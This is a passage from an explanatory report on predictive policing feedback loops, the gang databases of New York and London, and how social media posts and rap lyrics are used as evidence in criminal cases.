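| Start | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| After 1 month | 120 | 80 | 60 percent |
| After 12 months | 780 | 520 | 60 percent |

After a year the police have 13 times as many records, and these are just as misleading as the ones they started with. They may be more persuasive, because A now has 260 more recorded crimes than B, up from 20.

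The table shows averages, and a real city's results would vary by chance. With a starting record of 60 and 40, A's share would usually settle between 55 and 65 percent. If the starting record were only six and four, B would end up ahead about a quarter of the time. In both cases, the final split would depend on the starting record and luck, since the two areas have the same amount of crime.

If the areas differ slightly, so that an officer has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B. This can take a very long time. If each area starts with 100 records, a rough calculation suggests that B would need about three trillion records before it received 90 percent of the patrols. Software that gives less weight to old records, as PredPol does, could reach that point much faster.

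Crime reports from the public can greatly reduce errors in where patrols are sent, because people can call the police from places where no officer is looking. If residents of A and B report crime accurately, and their reports count as much as police discoveries, the 60–40 error in the example gradually disappears. Some error remains where crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data to compare two areas, the busier of which should have received 57 percent of the patrols. With police discoveries alone, the model sent all the patrols there. With accurate public reports given equal weight, their formula gives about 60 percent.

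But public reports can be biased too. Some people distrust the police too much to call them, while others call about Black neighbours who are only having a barbecue.

### Correcting for where police looked

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting this by discarding more of the crimes that police discover in the places they visit most. If 60 percent of patrols go to A, the software keeps each crime discovered in A with a probability of 40 percent and each crime discovered in B with a probability of 60 percent. In the first month of the example, it would keep on average 24 of the 60 crimes from A and 24 of the 40 from B. The two areas then add equal numbers of new entries, as they should. A's share of the record falls to about 57 percent after one month and 51 percent after a year.

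Police could also keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. The simplest way to do this is to divide the number of crimes discovered in each area by the number of checks made there, which gives one in ten for both areas.

Both methods require police to know how much they looked in each area, including when they found nothing. They also assume that a check is equally likely to uncover a given crime in every area. If officers in A write up minor offences that officers in B ignore, A will still look worse after the correction. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if recorded crime doesn't track real crime.

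### What happened when police used forecasts

The best evidence that forecasts don't necessarily make arrests more biased comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time to spare. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, and the officers didn't know which.

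The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested were about the same whether police used the algorithm's map or the other one. If the choice of map made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise about 70 percent of the time. There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had picked boxes with more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5 percent on the algorithm's days compared with 14.9 percent on the other days.

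This result deserves weight because it comes from real police work rather than a simulation. But the trial compared an algorithm with analysts who were also trying to predict crime, so it would have missed any bias that the two shared. Because the maps alternated from day to day, both also drew on the same growing crime record. Comparing them wouldn't have revealed a feedback loop that built up over months, since it would have affected both.

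The algorithm also used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report themselves. The urn model suggests that a feedback loop should be weaker with such data. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the forecasting method, warn that pessimism may be justified if police base predictions on arrests or personal information. Gang lists and social media profiles contain personal information.

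Chicago's list is a closer parallel to watching individuals. Researchers from RAND, a policy institute, compared people on an early version of the list with similar people who weren't on it. Richardson and colleagues report that those on the list were 50 percent more likely to have at least one new police contact card in the following year. This suggests that being on the list led to more records. It doesn't show that those records then raised people's scores, because contact cards weren't among the published factors in the score, although an arrest for drugs, violence or a weapon would have raised it.

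Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) examined the link between police presence and arrests, using anonymised smartphone data to follow nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. Police spent 0.36 percent more time in a neighbourhood for each percentage point increase in its share of Black residents, so a 50-point difference would mean roughly 18 percent more time. The disparity remained after the researchers accounted for population density, income and other measures of social status, and the demand for policing that crime creates.

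Patterns of police presence statistically explained 57 percent of the higher arrest rate in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. Arrests could themselves account for some of the extra presence, because making an arrest takes time. Still, the finding fits the idea that arrest records partly measure where officers were.

### People draw different lessons from the same bias

Researchers who find bias in police data may still disagree with police and residents about what to do next. In *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about a crime-prediction algorithm that no police force had adopted. Seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers and five came from the public sector, including two from the police.

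The algorithm's developers found that when crime rose in wealthy neighbourhoods, arrests rose there and fell in poor neighbourhoods. They suspected that police had limited resources and prioritised wealthy areas, and suggested distributing patrols according to need. That could mean more police in poor neighbourhoods, nearly the opposite of what many critics of predictive policing want.

Some interviewees also saw the bias as a reason to allocate patrols more fairly. Others thought it was a reason to reject such software altogether, or to spend money on repairing families and communities instead of on policing. Those with personal experience of the criminal justice system tended to think the bias had systemic causes, so they didn't expect better patrol maps to fix it. The sample is small, and several people hadn't heard of the algorithm, so we can't tell how common each view is in Chicago.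 But the disagreement makes sense, because measuring bias doesn't show how much policing a neighbourhood should have.

Online, too, if an audit showed that police watched Black teenagers more closely than white teenagers who behaved the same way, police could make the numbers equal by watching more white teenagers. Many people who had asked for the audit would probably consider that a failure.

### Is there a feedback loop on social media?

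None of this research measured a feedback loop in social media monitoring, but there are good reasons to expect one. Police probably find most of the relevant posts themselves, so online monitoring resembles the version of the urn model without public reports. Boston's officers can also follow the platforms' friend suggestions, which lead from one watched account to the next, much like the lines on a Palantir diagram.

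Online monitoring might be even worse than the urn model in one respect. Officers in the model add a record only when they discover a real crime, but officers on social media may add one because of a gesture, a lyric or a cap. Suppose an officer misreads one in every 100 harmless posts as a sign of gang membership. The chance of at least one mistake is 18 percent if the officer reads 20 posts by one teenager, and over 99 percent if the officer reads 500 posts by another. The second teenager would almost certainly look suspicious, simply because the officer had read more posts. If a new record can also renew an old entry in a gang database, the label could last for as long as police keep watching.

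Other features of online monitoring might weaken the loop. A keyword alert can cover a whole city, regardless of whom police watched before. Forecasts that use tweets add information that police didn't produce, although Gerber's Chicago model still relied on police records of past crime. An officer who has watched an account for months and found nothing could take that as evidence of innocence and stop watching.

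That last safeguard works only if someone records the searches that found nothing. Boston's monitoring reports leave them out, so nobody could use the reports to apply the correction that Ensign and colleagues propose. A police force that wanted to test for a loop could log every account its officers view. It could then give reviewers equal numbers of posts from watched accounts and from similar accounts that police had never watched, without telling them which were which. If the reviewers found suspicious posts equally often in both groups, the longer police files on the watched accounts would mostly reflect how long officers had been watching them.

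## What did official inquiries find in the gang databases of New York and London?

Official inquiries found that police in both cities had listed people on weak evidence and kept some of them listed for too long. In New York, a single social media post could put someone in the gang database, and the police file often didn't describe the post. In London, police listed many people who had no recent record of violence and shared their names too widely. London's police closed their database in 2024, after accepting in a legal settlement that they had run it unlawfully. New York's police still use theirs, although it shrank by almost half between 2022 and late 2025. Plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit are seeking to shut it down.

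### How New York lists someone

The NYPD's *Criminal Group Database* (2026), a policy dated 4 February, sets out the current rules for New York's database. Suppose, for example, that a detective finds a public post in which a 17-year-old in Brooklyn poses with friends and mentions a local crew in the caption.

The detective must work in the Intelligence Bureau, a borough narcotics command or a gun violence suppression unit to nominate the teenager. One of the two possible grounds is self-admission, which can be a statement to an officer or a post on the teenager's own account. The other is a reasonable belief, formed during an investigation, that the teenager belongs to a criminal group. For that, two independent and reliable sources other than the detective must also identify the teenager as a member, but both can be police officers. Neither ground requires police to suspect the teenager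 of a particular crime, and the policy doesn't define a criminal group.

Under an internal NYPD memo from October 2023, people can admit gang membership online through "the use of language and symbols demonstrating membership", so a caption doesn't have to say "I am a member". The memo isn't public, but the New York City Department of Investigation's *Update on NYPD's Implementation of DOI's 2023 Criminal Group Database Recommendations* (2025) quotes it. The department is the city's anti-corruption agency and includes the inspector general who oversees the police.

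The detective must write an explanation and attach supporting documents. If the detective's supervisor agrees, the nomination goes to the Social Media Analysis and Research Team and its supervisor, who can approve it, reject it or ask for more analysis. This team reviews every nomination, including those unrelated to social media. Its members probably interpret posts better than most officers do, but all the reviewers work for the police, and none of them asks the teenager what the post meant.

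An officer then adds the teenager to the database by hand, because the policy doesn't allow automatic entries. In a draft of the policy, the NYPD said the database didn't use artificial intelligence or machine learning. It removed that statement from the final version, as it did in its policies on monitoring tools, citing the lack of standard definitions. A person makes the final decision, but software may still have led the detective to the post.

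Because the teenager is under 18, the detective must tell a parent or guardian within 60 days, unless this would interfere with an active investigation.

Police review entries every two years for minors and every three years for adults. They must remove a person unless at least one of these is true:

- Police have arrested the person for a violent crime, for possessing a weapon or for a crime that furthered the group's activities, and the arrest isn't sealed.
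- The person is on parole or probation.
- The person is in custody.

Police can therefore add someone to the database because of a post, but they can't use posts to renew the entry. This weakens any feedback loop in which an officer keeps misreading a teenager's posts. But an arrest can renew the entry even without a conviction, and police can add a removed person again because of a new post.

Removal hides the label from searches but doesn't delete the file. There is also no appeal, and in 2023 the NYPD rejected a recommendation to create one for minors who had stayed out of contact with the police for a year.

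### What the inspector general found in 2023

The New York City Department of Investigation's *An Investigation into NYPD's Criminal Group Database* (2023) reported the results of an inquiry that the inspector general began in 2018. In December 2022 the database listed 16,141 people, down from about 34,000 at the start. Ninety-nine percent were Black or Hispanic and 98 percent were male. About 10 percent had been minors when police added them. Police had also listed two 11-year-olds and five 12-year-olds but later removed them.

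The NYPD says the racial makeup of the list reflects who belongs to the city's street gangs. In 2018 its chief of detectives, Dermot Shea, told the city council that 90 percent of the people listed had been arrested for at least one felony and half for at least one robbery. If those figures are right, police weren't picking people at random, but an arrest for robbery doesn't show that someone belongs to a gang. The inspector general didn't compare the people listed with others who had similar records, so the inquiry couldn't establish whether police had passed over white people who met the same criteria.

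At the time, police could use either of two sets of criteria. Option A was much like today's rules. Option B required two weaker signs, such as spending time at a "known" gang location, associating with known members, having certain tattoos, or often wearing a gang's colours and using its hand signs. The people listed in December 2022 had entered on these grounds:

| Grounds for entry | People | Share |
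|---|---|---|
| Option A only | 7,104 | 44 percent |
| Option B only | 1,933 | 12 percent |
| Both | 7,104 | 44 percent |
| Total | 16,141 | 100 percent |

Officers cited self-admission 10,326 times, more than any other ground. This figure combines statements to police with social media posts, so it doesn't show how many people were listed because of something they put online. The distinction matters because officers documented the two differently. When someone told an officer they belonged to a gang, the file generally included the officer's name, the date and what the person said, but when the admission was a post, the file often included very little detail.

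The inspectors read the files of 494 people whom police had added since 2018. Some files contained only an officer's request to add a named person as a member of a named gang. In others, officers cited "social media content" without describing it, or linked to a whole Facebook or Instagram account instead of a post. In several cases police had treated certain emojis, or a photograph with known gang members, as an admission of gang membership. Such emojis and photographs are poor evidence even when an officer describes them well, because young men may be bluffing, as Stuart found in Chicago, or posing with a relative.

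Under Option B, an officer who saw someone make a gang's hand sign in the street would probably not have had enough to list that person. If the same person posted a photograph of the gesture, however, it could count twice, as a hand sign and as a social media post. An NYPD representative told the inspectors that writing "Happy Birthday" on a gang member's Facebook page could make someone a "known associate". In several files, being Facebook friends was enough. A newly listed person could then serve as the known gang member in someone else's file, so the list could spread from friend to friend.

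Police sometimes described an entire public housing development as a gang location. Two minors were listed partly for spending time at such locations, even though they lived there.

Other files lacked the evidence the rules required. Of 136 people listed at least partly because two sources had identified them, 27 had only one named source and ten had none. Fewer than a third of the files that relied on known associates explained the association properly.

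None of this proves that the people weren't gang members, since an officer may have seen an unmistakable admission and described it badly. But a supervisor reading the file couldn't have known that, so the several levels of review offered less protection than they seemed to. In about 10 percent of the files, the same person also filled more than one role in the process.

Renewals got even less scrutiny. One detective decided them, usually alone, and typically had 400 to 450 entries to review each day. Finishing that many in eight hours would allow little more than a minute for each. Of the 211 people in the sample whose entries police had reviewed, only 18 had their review on time, and another 179 were overdue. Some people stayed on the list because their social media accounts were still online, and the files rarely recorded what they had posted since.

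The consequences of a weak entry depend partly on who can see it. A small unit controlled the database, and about 10,000 officers could open the forms behind an entry, but all of the city's roughly 33,000 officers could search for a name and see the person's alleged gang. The 2026 policy still describes access as limited, although it confirms that these searches show the gang's name. It also says that an entry is only a lead and can't by itself justify a stop or an arrest.

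The inspector general found no evidence that being listed had harmed anyone, which critics dispute.

### What had changed by 2025

The NYPD accepted 11 of the inspector general's 17 recommendations, rejected five and said it would consider one. In October 2023 it abolished Option B and adopted the current grounds for renewal. The inspector general then checked the records of 531 people. Of these, 148 were new entries and 383 had been due for review between 2020 and 2024.

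Social media had become the main way onto the list:

| Basis for the new entry | People |
|---|---|
| Social media posts alone | 97 |
| Two sources | 31 |
| Statement to police | 13 |
| Social media posts and sources | 7 |

About two-thirds of the new entries were based solely on social media posts. The files were better than before, and those that relied on posts now included screenshots, video or audio. However, the New York City Department of Investigation says the embedded images were too small for its inspectors to assess, so they relied mostly on the officers' descriptions. The inspectors could confirm that officers had filled in the forms more carefully, but not that the posts were admissions.

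The 31 entries based on two sources were less convincing. Three officers had written 19 of them, mostly by copying and pasting the same few phrases, and one of these officers pasted in the wrong person's name. In four cases the officer who made the nomination was also one of the two supposedly independent sources, which the 2026 policy forbids.

Police seem to be adding far fewer people than they used to. The sample suggests about 20 a month, whereas The Intercept reported in 2019 that they had added nearly 2,500 in a year. But many of the new people, 80 of the 148, were under 18. The sample covers a longer period for minors than for adults, but even allowing for that, minors made up over 40 percent of additions.

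The inspectors found no completed notification to the parents of any of these 80 minors. For 53 of them, police said that telling the parents could compromise an investigation or only noted that a case was open. That may be a good reason in some cases, but police applied this exception to two-thirds of the children, so it had largely become the normal practice. For three others, there was a note that a parent had been told, but police had not completed the form to confirm it.

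Renewals still depended on one person, who signed each form twice, once as the reporting officer and once as the reviewing supervisor. The follow-up also found that under the old rules, police renewed the entries of 195 people in the sample and gave "social media account active" as the reason for 21 of them, or about 11 percent. After the rules changed, all but one of the 86 renewals fitted the new criteria, and police later removed the exception. None of these renewal forms had documents attached to prove the arrest, probation or custody that justified the renewal.

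The worst problem was that reviews were late. In the sample, reviews of 151 entries were at least six months overdue, some by more than five years. A programming error had also given people listed at 16 or 17 a review after three years instead of two.

In September 2025, after the inspectors asked for more records, the NYPD found another 3,846 entries that its software had never queued for review. It kept 368 of these people and removed the other 3,478, so about 90 percent no longer met the department's own standard for staying on the list. The people removed may have been gang members when police added them, but officers who searched their names could still have seen a gang label that should have been deleted. In 2023 the NYPD had rejected a recommendation to review the whole database within a year. That review could have caught many of these entries sooner.

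By 6 October 2025 the database listed 8,563 people, down from 13,989 in June 2024. Clearing this backlog accounted for almost two-thirds of the drop. The decline therefore mostly reflects police starting to apply their rules for removal, and is weak evidence that gangs in New York had shrunk. The NYPD told the inspectors that no review was now more than eight days late.

The inspector general made 13 new recommendations. In a letter of 15 January 2026, the NYPD (2026) accepted all of them, including one that a supervisor must approve every renewal. The policy it published three weeks later includes several of the changes. For example, police must check every three months that they have notified parents, and every six months that no renewal is based on an arrest that has since been sealed. But the policy doesn't mention supervisors approving renewals. The requirement may be in an internal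 memo, or the department may not have introduced it yet.

The New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report* (2026) lists the 13 recommendations as accepted in principle and says that the inspector general will assess them in the 2027 report.

### The lawsuit in New York

Some people believe New York's gang database is discriminatory by design, and better paperwork wouldn't satisfy them. Three Black men sued the city in 2025 on behalf of all Black and Latino people whom police have listed or will list. They first used pseudonyms but gave their real names in *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Rice, Davis and McAllister, 2026), where they say that none of them has ever belonged to a criminal group. Quamari McAllister, who was a teenager when police listed him, is now an emergency medical technician with the city's fire department.

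The men allege that the criteria are vague enough for officers to label almost any group of friends a gang, and that police use this freedom to target Black and Latino people. They also say the database discourages free speech and leads officers to hold people for hours after minor offences. They want the court to shut the database down.

According to the complaint, one police training presentation listed "Mexican" tattoos and attendance at the Puerto Rican Day Parade as possible signs of gang membership. The presentation's photographs of supposed gang behaviour allegedly all showed Black or Latino people, including the tennis player Serena Williams and the rapper Drake. The complaint also says that the database leaves out the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and Russian and Albanian crime organisations.

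The NYPD says the database covers violent street gangs. If police choose groups on that basis, the list could be almost entirely Black and Latino even if every officer applied the criteria fairly to individuals. The court would then have to consider why police limited the database to street gangs. Street gangs may be responsible for more shootings than the groups left out, which would be a reason unrelated to race. The training slides, if the complaint describes them accurately, would be harder to explain that way.

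On 29 December 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn let all the claims against the city proceed but dismissed three police officials from the case, because suing them in their official roles duplicated the claims against the city (Cogan, 2025, *Memorandum Decision and Order*). At this stage a judge must assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not decide whether police discriminated or whether the database is unlawful.

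The city mainly argued that the men couldn't ask for a court order because they couldn't show that police would probably harm them again. It relied on a 1983 case about a man whom a Los Angeles officer had put in a chokehold. The Supreme Court held that one such incident didn't show that police would do it to him again. Judge Cogan found the New York case different because two of the men described repeated stops. Devone Rice, for instance, says that in September 2023 officers arrested him for jaywalking and held him for about five hours, while gang detectives questioned him about other matters. Cogan was more sceptical about McAllister, whom police had stopped only twice.

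Cogan also refused, for now, to let the men represent everyone on the list. He wanted to see more evidence first, including police records about the three men. He denied them anonymity partly because the city couldn't check their claims without knowing who they were. They filed the new complaint under their own names on 20 January 2026.

According to the complaint, the database has roughly 13,200 active members, a figure from before the police cleared their backlog, and about 14,100 people are on an "inactive" list. Tyzjay Davis, who is on the inactive list, alleges that officers still stop him and call him a known gang member in their paperwork. If that's true, removal doesn't hide the label as completely as the policy says.

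The police records the judge wants could help settle some of this, at least for the three men. In an earlier case, someone else sued the city in 2018, claiming that being listed had affected their employment. The city produced the person's database record, which showed that police had listed them solely because of their social media posts. A judge dismissed the case in 2021.

In May 2022, city council members introduced a bill to abolish the database, but the bill was still in committee when the inspector general reported in April 2023.

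### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) created the Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after riots in the city the previous summer. Unlike New York's database, it ranked people. The Met gave each person a harm score based on police intelligence and records of violence and weapons offences. The score determined whether the person was labelled red, amber or green, with red meaning the highest risk of violence.

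To list someone, police needed intelligence from more than one source that the person belonged to a gang. A source could be another public body, such as a local council. Police scored people only after listing them, so a person with no points could still be listed as a gang member.

Amnesty International (2018) reported in *Trapped in the Matrix* that London's Gangs Matrix listed 3,806 people in October 2017 and that 40 percent of them had a harm score of zero. The youngest was 12. Seventy-eight percent of those listed were Black, compared with 13 percent of Londoners and 27 percent of the people whom police held responsible for serious youth violence.

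The last comparison is the most useful because it addresses whether violence can explain the racial makeup of the list. It is imperfect because serious youth violence includes many attacks unrelated to gangs, and the people behind gang violence may be a different group. But a review by the mayor's office, published in December 2018, also concluded that young Black men were over-represented relative to their likelihood of committing violence or becoming victims of it.

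Amnesty also found that police used social media to decide who was in a gang. Officers could treat sharing a music video that featured gang names or signs as evidence of membership. This is weaker evidence than the self-admission New York requires, because a teenager may share a video simply because they like a local rapper, and know nothing about the gang in the song.

In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces Britain's data protection law, found that the Met had broken that law in several serious ways. The matrix didn't clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people removed from the matrix, so police could keep monitoring them. The Met had also shared information about people on the matrix with other organisations without considering whether each one needed it. The regulator ordered the Met to fix these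 problems within six months.

A leak in Newham, a borough in east London, showed the risk of sharing the list. In 2017 a council employee emailed an unredacted version, which named 203 people, to 44 people inside and outside the council. Photographs of it later reached rival gang members through Snapchat, showing them whom the police considered their rivals. Newham had several serious incidents of gang violence that year, and some of the victims were on the list. The regulator fined the council £145,000 in 2019 but said it couldn't establish that the leak had caused any of the violence.

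The human rights group Liberty then took the Met to court on behalf of the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST. The two sides settled in November 2022, shortly before the hearing. According to Liberty, the Met accepted that it had run the matrix unlawfully and breached people's right to private and family life. It agreed to remove more than a thousand people it considered low risk.

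In February 2024 the Met closed the matrix and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which police use to identify the people doing the most harm through violence, whether or not they belong to a gang. This criterion fits the police's stated aim better than gang membership did. Police no longer need to decide whether a photograph or a song proves membership, and the assessment should leave out people like those who had a harm score of zero on the matrix. However, it still depends on police records and intelligence, including any bias they contain.

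### How London's police monitor drill

The Met continued to monitor young people's music after it closed the matrix. Project Alpha, a unit it set up in 2019, searches social media, especially drill videos, for signs of gang violence. The Guardian reported in 2022 that an internal assessment of the project described large-scale profiling of young people, mainly males aged 15 to 21. Such an assessment sets out what a project may involve, so it doesn't show how many people the unit profiled.

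Police requests to take music down are better documented. In 2022 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the Met how often it had made such requests. Between June 2021 and May 2022 the Met had made 286 requests, all concerning drill, for social media and streaming companies to review or remove music. The companies removed it in 255 cases.

Drill may well refer to real shootings more often than other music does, so the police had some reason to concentrate on it. But a removal rate of 89 percent doesn't show that 89 percent of the videos were dangerous. A company warned by the police may remove a video because it can't check the warning and doesn't want to be blamed for a killing.

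In the one case the board examined in detail, Meta removed a clip of a song by the rapper Chinx (OS) from Instagram in January 2022, after the Met warned that it could lead to retaliation. Meta decided that the lyrics contained a veiled threat because they referred to an earlier shooting. The board found too little evidence of a credible threat and overturned the removal. The case shows that a company with a large moderation staff could accept a police reading of a lyric that didn't hold up when someone outside the police examined it, though one case can't show how often the police were wrong.

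### How the two cities compare

New York and London have similar populations, but New York's gang database listed about four times as many people in 2022 as London's did in 2017. Even after the 2025 removals, New York's was more than twice the size London's had been in 2017.

Both lists were racially skewed, New York's more than London's. Black and Hispanic people make up roughly half of New York's residents, so a Black or Hispanic resident was more than 80 times as likely to be listed in 2022 as anyone else. In London, a Black resident was about 24 times as likely to be listed as someone who wasn't Black. The two ratios compare different groups, and neither measures bias, because neither accounts for who was involved in violence. Amnesty and the mayor's office tried to account for violence in London, but New York's inspector general didn't, so the NYPD's explanation for its list remains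 largely untested.

The inquiries also had different powers. Britain's data regulator could order the police to change, whereas New York's inspector general could only make recommendations, some of which the NYPD rejected. But the Met still kept the matrix for more than five years after the regulator's 2018 order, and agreed to remove most of the low-risk people on it only when facing a court hearing.

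No inquiry in either city measured how many of the people listed were really gang members. That would be hard to do, but New York could start by giving independent reviewers a manageable random sample of the posts that police counted as admissions of gang membership. The reviewers could include people who know the neighbourhoods, like the local experts who interpreted tweets in Chicago. If they agreed with the police about nearly all the posts, the NYPD could defend its list much better than it can now.

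## What happens when posts and gang labels reach courts and immigration agencies?

A post can help prosecutors identify a defendant, connect him to other people, suggest a motive or prove that he joined a conspiracy. Some posts, such as a message asking to buy a gun, are strong evidence, while a "like" proves very little. In immigration cases, the gang label itself can count against people, who usually have fewer ways to challenge it than criminal defendants do.

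### How a post becomes evidence

Suppose a security camera records a gunman in an unusual white jacket, and prosecutors find an Instagram photograph of a young man wearing a matching jacket that afternoon. They must first show that the account is his, perhaps with login records or a phone number, because anyone can open an account in someone else's name. The photograph can then help identify him as the gunman, unless the jacket is common in the neighbourhood.

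Prosecutors could also use a post of the young man with a second suspect to show that the two know each other, and a post in which he mourns a friend whom the victim's crew had killed to suggest that he wanted revenge. But neighbours usually know each other, and most people who mourn a murdered friend don't shoot anyone.

Posts are especially useful to prosecutors in conspiracy cases. To prove a conspiracy in New York, prosecutors must show that people agreed to commit a crime and that at least one of them did something to further it, known as an overt act. The act doesn't have to be a crime itself, so sending a Facebook message can qualify.

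Federal prosecutors can also use RICO, a law against racketeering. *Is Gang Membership a Crime* explains that a RICO conspiracy requires no overt act and carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors can use gang signs, tattoos and social media posts to show that a defendant associated with a gang. They must still prove that he agreed to take part in its crimes, so a photograph with gang members can be evidence but shouldn't be enough to convict him.

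### Is half the evidence from social media?

Jeffrey Lane, the sociologist who studied teenagers in Harlem, and Fanny Ramirez examined how prosecutors used posts in seven Manhattan gang indictments. In *When status updates become evidence of gang involvement*, they counted 1,281 alleged overt acts, 617 of them (48 percent) on social media.

The 48 percent figure covers alleged acts in seven cases from one borough, though people sometimes wrongly repeat it as a share of all the evidence in New York's indictments. Manhattan prosecutors had filed 14 indictments of this kind by June 2014, so the seven were at most half of them. Lane and Ramirez don't name the seven cases in their summary, so it's unclear whether the Harlem indictments of 2014, the best-known case, are among them.

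A count of overt acts also doesn't measure how much each one matters. If an indictment lists one shooting and nine messages about it, 90 percent of the acts are on social media, but the shooting is still the main reason for the case. An indictment contains only allegations, and the prosecution may rely on different evidence at trial.

Even so, the study shows that posts were a routine part of these cases. Prosecutors used them to link defendants to each other, to show that defendants called themselves gang members, and as time-stamped admissions. They could also use posts to redefine the cases and charges.

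Lane and Ramirez object most to what they call the conflation of "saying and doing". In their view, prosecutors treated every communication as an action and took boasts at face value. This is a good objection to many posts. A prosecutor could easily have treated a week of posts by Tevin, the young man in Chicago who borrowed a pistol to look dangerous, as overt acts. But some messages are also actions, since someone who messages a friend about where to find a rival has helped the friend, even without leaving home.

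### Operation Crew Cut

In October 2012, New York's police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, announced Operation Crew Cut in a speech that ABC7 New York published in full. The police department would double its gang division from about 150 detectives to 300 and focus on "crews", loose groups of young men who identified with a block or one side of a housing project. Kelly said that crews fought over turf and insults rather than drug markets, and were responsible for at least 30 percent of the city's shootings.

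Social media was central to the plan. The department's Juvenile Justice Division would monitor Facebook and YouTube for admissions of crimes and plans for future ones, and keep an updated dictionary of the crews' slang. Officers could use laptops with untraceable internet connections and go online under false names if they registered the names with the department. Police lawyers would join the gang units to coordinate arrests and prosecutions with the city's district attorneys.

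Kelly's main example was a case in Brooklyn, where police had just arrested 49 members of two crews, the Very Crispy Gangsters and the Rockstars. Detectives had used the crews' Facebook boasts to map three years of alleged crimes. To intimidate informants, gang members had also posted court protection orders that identified people who had complained about them. Posts like these give police a strong reason to look at social media, because the posts themselves put people in danger.

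Alongside the policy's arrests, Kelly wanted youth officers to visit crew members at home and offer them a choice between support programmes and another arrest.

### The Harlem indictments of 2014

On 4 June 2014, police raided the Grant and Manhattanville Houses, two public housing projects in West Harlem. Prosecutors announced charges against 103 people. They described 36 as members of the gang 3 Staccs and 67 as members of its rivals, Make It Happen Boys and Money Avenue. The district attorney's announcement, reposted as *103 Gang Members Indicted*, called the case the largest gang indictment in the city's history.

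The investigation behind the case lasted 4½ years, so it began well before Kelly announced Operation Crew Cut. The policy may have added detectives in the later stages, but it can't be why the investigation started.

According to the two indictments, the feud involved two homicides, 19 non-fatal shootings and about 50 shootings that hit nobody. One of the dead was Tayshana Murphy, an 18-year-old basketball star, and courts had already convicted two men of her murder. Prosecutors charged all 103 people with conspiracy to commit gang assault, and some with more serious crimes, including attempted murder and conspiracy to murder.

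The Los Angeles Times' *Police charge 103 in Harlem sweep of gangs involved in turf war* (2014) quotes the district attorney, Cyrus Vance, as saying that investigators reviewed more than a million social media pages. The case also drew on their analysis of over 40,000 phone calls from jails and prisons and hundreds of hours of surveillance video.

The indictments cited hundreds of Facebook posts and messages, and investigators went through more than a thousand pages for each one. Most of the pages were presumably irrelevant, and many may have belonged to people who were never charged.

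The allegations against one defendant show how much the posts could differ as evidence. Prosecutors charged Isaac Waterman, 20, with conspiracy. The indictment alleged that he used Facebook to try to buy a gun and get bullets, posted messages about the Make It Happen Boys, and had a loaded revolver in the lobby of a building in November 2012 (DNAinfo, 2014). If the allegations are true, the revolver would be serious even without the posts, and the attempt to buy a gun is good evidence that he planned to use it. The messages about the gang are much weaker evidence, since people who live near a gang also talk about it.

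The sweep also included people already in custody. Darrell Rhett was serving up to five years after pleading guilty to gang assault for shooting at a rival in 2011, when he was 17. His sister told DNAinfo (2014) that he was working towards a high school diploma and hoped to go to college after his release in June 2015. The new case threatened those plans. A critic in the same article called it "the steamroller approach to criminal justice".

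Lane has mixed views about such prosecutions. He wrote for the American Sociological Association that social media mostly helped police catch people responsible for serious gun violence. But he also found cases where it pulled back young people who had been leaving gangs. He describes friends who effectively informed on each other without meaning to, because police could read their posts about one another.

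### Two brothers and the Goodfellas

By 2011, Asheem Henry was 20, had distanced himself from his Harlem crew, the Goodfellas, and had started college in New Jersey. That November, he and 18 other young men were charged with conspiracy and other crimes. The Nation reports that prosecutors cited his earlier guilty plea for possessing a weapon, along with pictures of him and the crew from when he was a minor, which had been posted before the weapon charge. He accepted a plea deal with a reduced sentence.

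Social media gives prosecutors an advantage in a conspiracy case. A witness may forget who stood on a corner four years ago, but a photograph still shows who was there, and it doesn't show that someone has since left the group. Lane writes that the young people in these cases were "accountable to any information from anytime, anywhere" on social media.

Five months after Asheem's arrest, police arrested his younger brother Jelani for a shooting outside a housing project. Prosecutors had an eyewitness account and Jelani's Facebook "likes" on photographs of the Goodfellas. A judge refused bail, and Jelani spent 19 months in jail, several of them in solitary confinement.

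The eyewitness probably contributed to Jelani's being refused bail, although his case is often told as if the "likes" alone put him in jail. It isn't possible to tell how much each mattered, but the "likes" should have counted for almost nothing. He could hardly avoid seeing pictures of his own brother's friends, and clicking on them is little evidence of whether he shot at anyone. The case ended because he had not received a speedy trial, so no jury decided whether he was guilty.

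A defence lawyer might want the rest of a conversation to show that an apparent threat was a joke, but it can be hard to get. In *Defending against social media*, Lane, Ramirez and Patton (2024) interviewed public defenders in New York, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, and identified three disadvantages for these defendants: overly broad search warrants, platforms that cooperate unequally with the two sides, and evidence that prejudices the court. A prosecutor can use a warrant to get someone's private messages from a platform, whereas a defence lawyer generally can't.

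### Do people judge lyrics more harshly if they think they're rap?

Rap lyrics are a special case because the writer may have invented the crime they describe. In the 1990s, the psychologist Carrie Fried tested whether people read rap differently from other music. She gave people in places like malls and coffee houses some lines from "Bad Man's Blunder", a 1960 song by the folk group the Kingston Trio, in which the singer shoots a deputy. She told some that the lines were rap and others that they were country. Those who were told they were rap judged them more negatively on every question.

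Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016), in *The Threatening Nature of "Rap" Music*, repeated the experiment online with 126 people. Participants rated the lyrics on 14 statements, such as whether they were threatening, should carry a warning or described the writer's real life. A second experiment used lines from Johnny Cash's "A Boy Named Sue". A third used the folk song again, but also told people whether the writer was Black or white and did not tell one group the genre.

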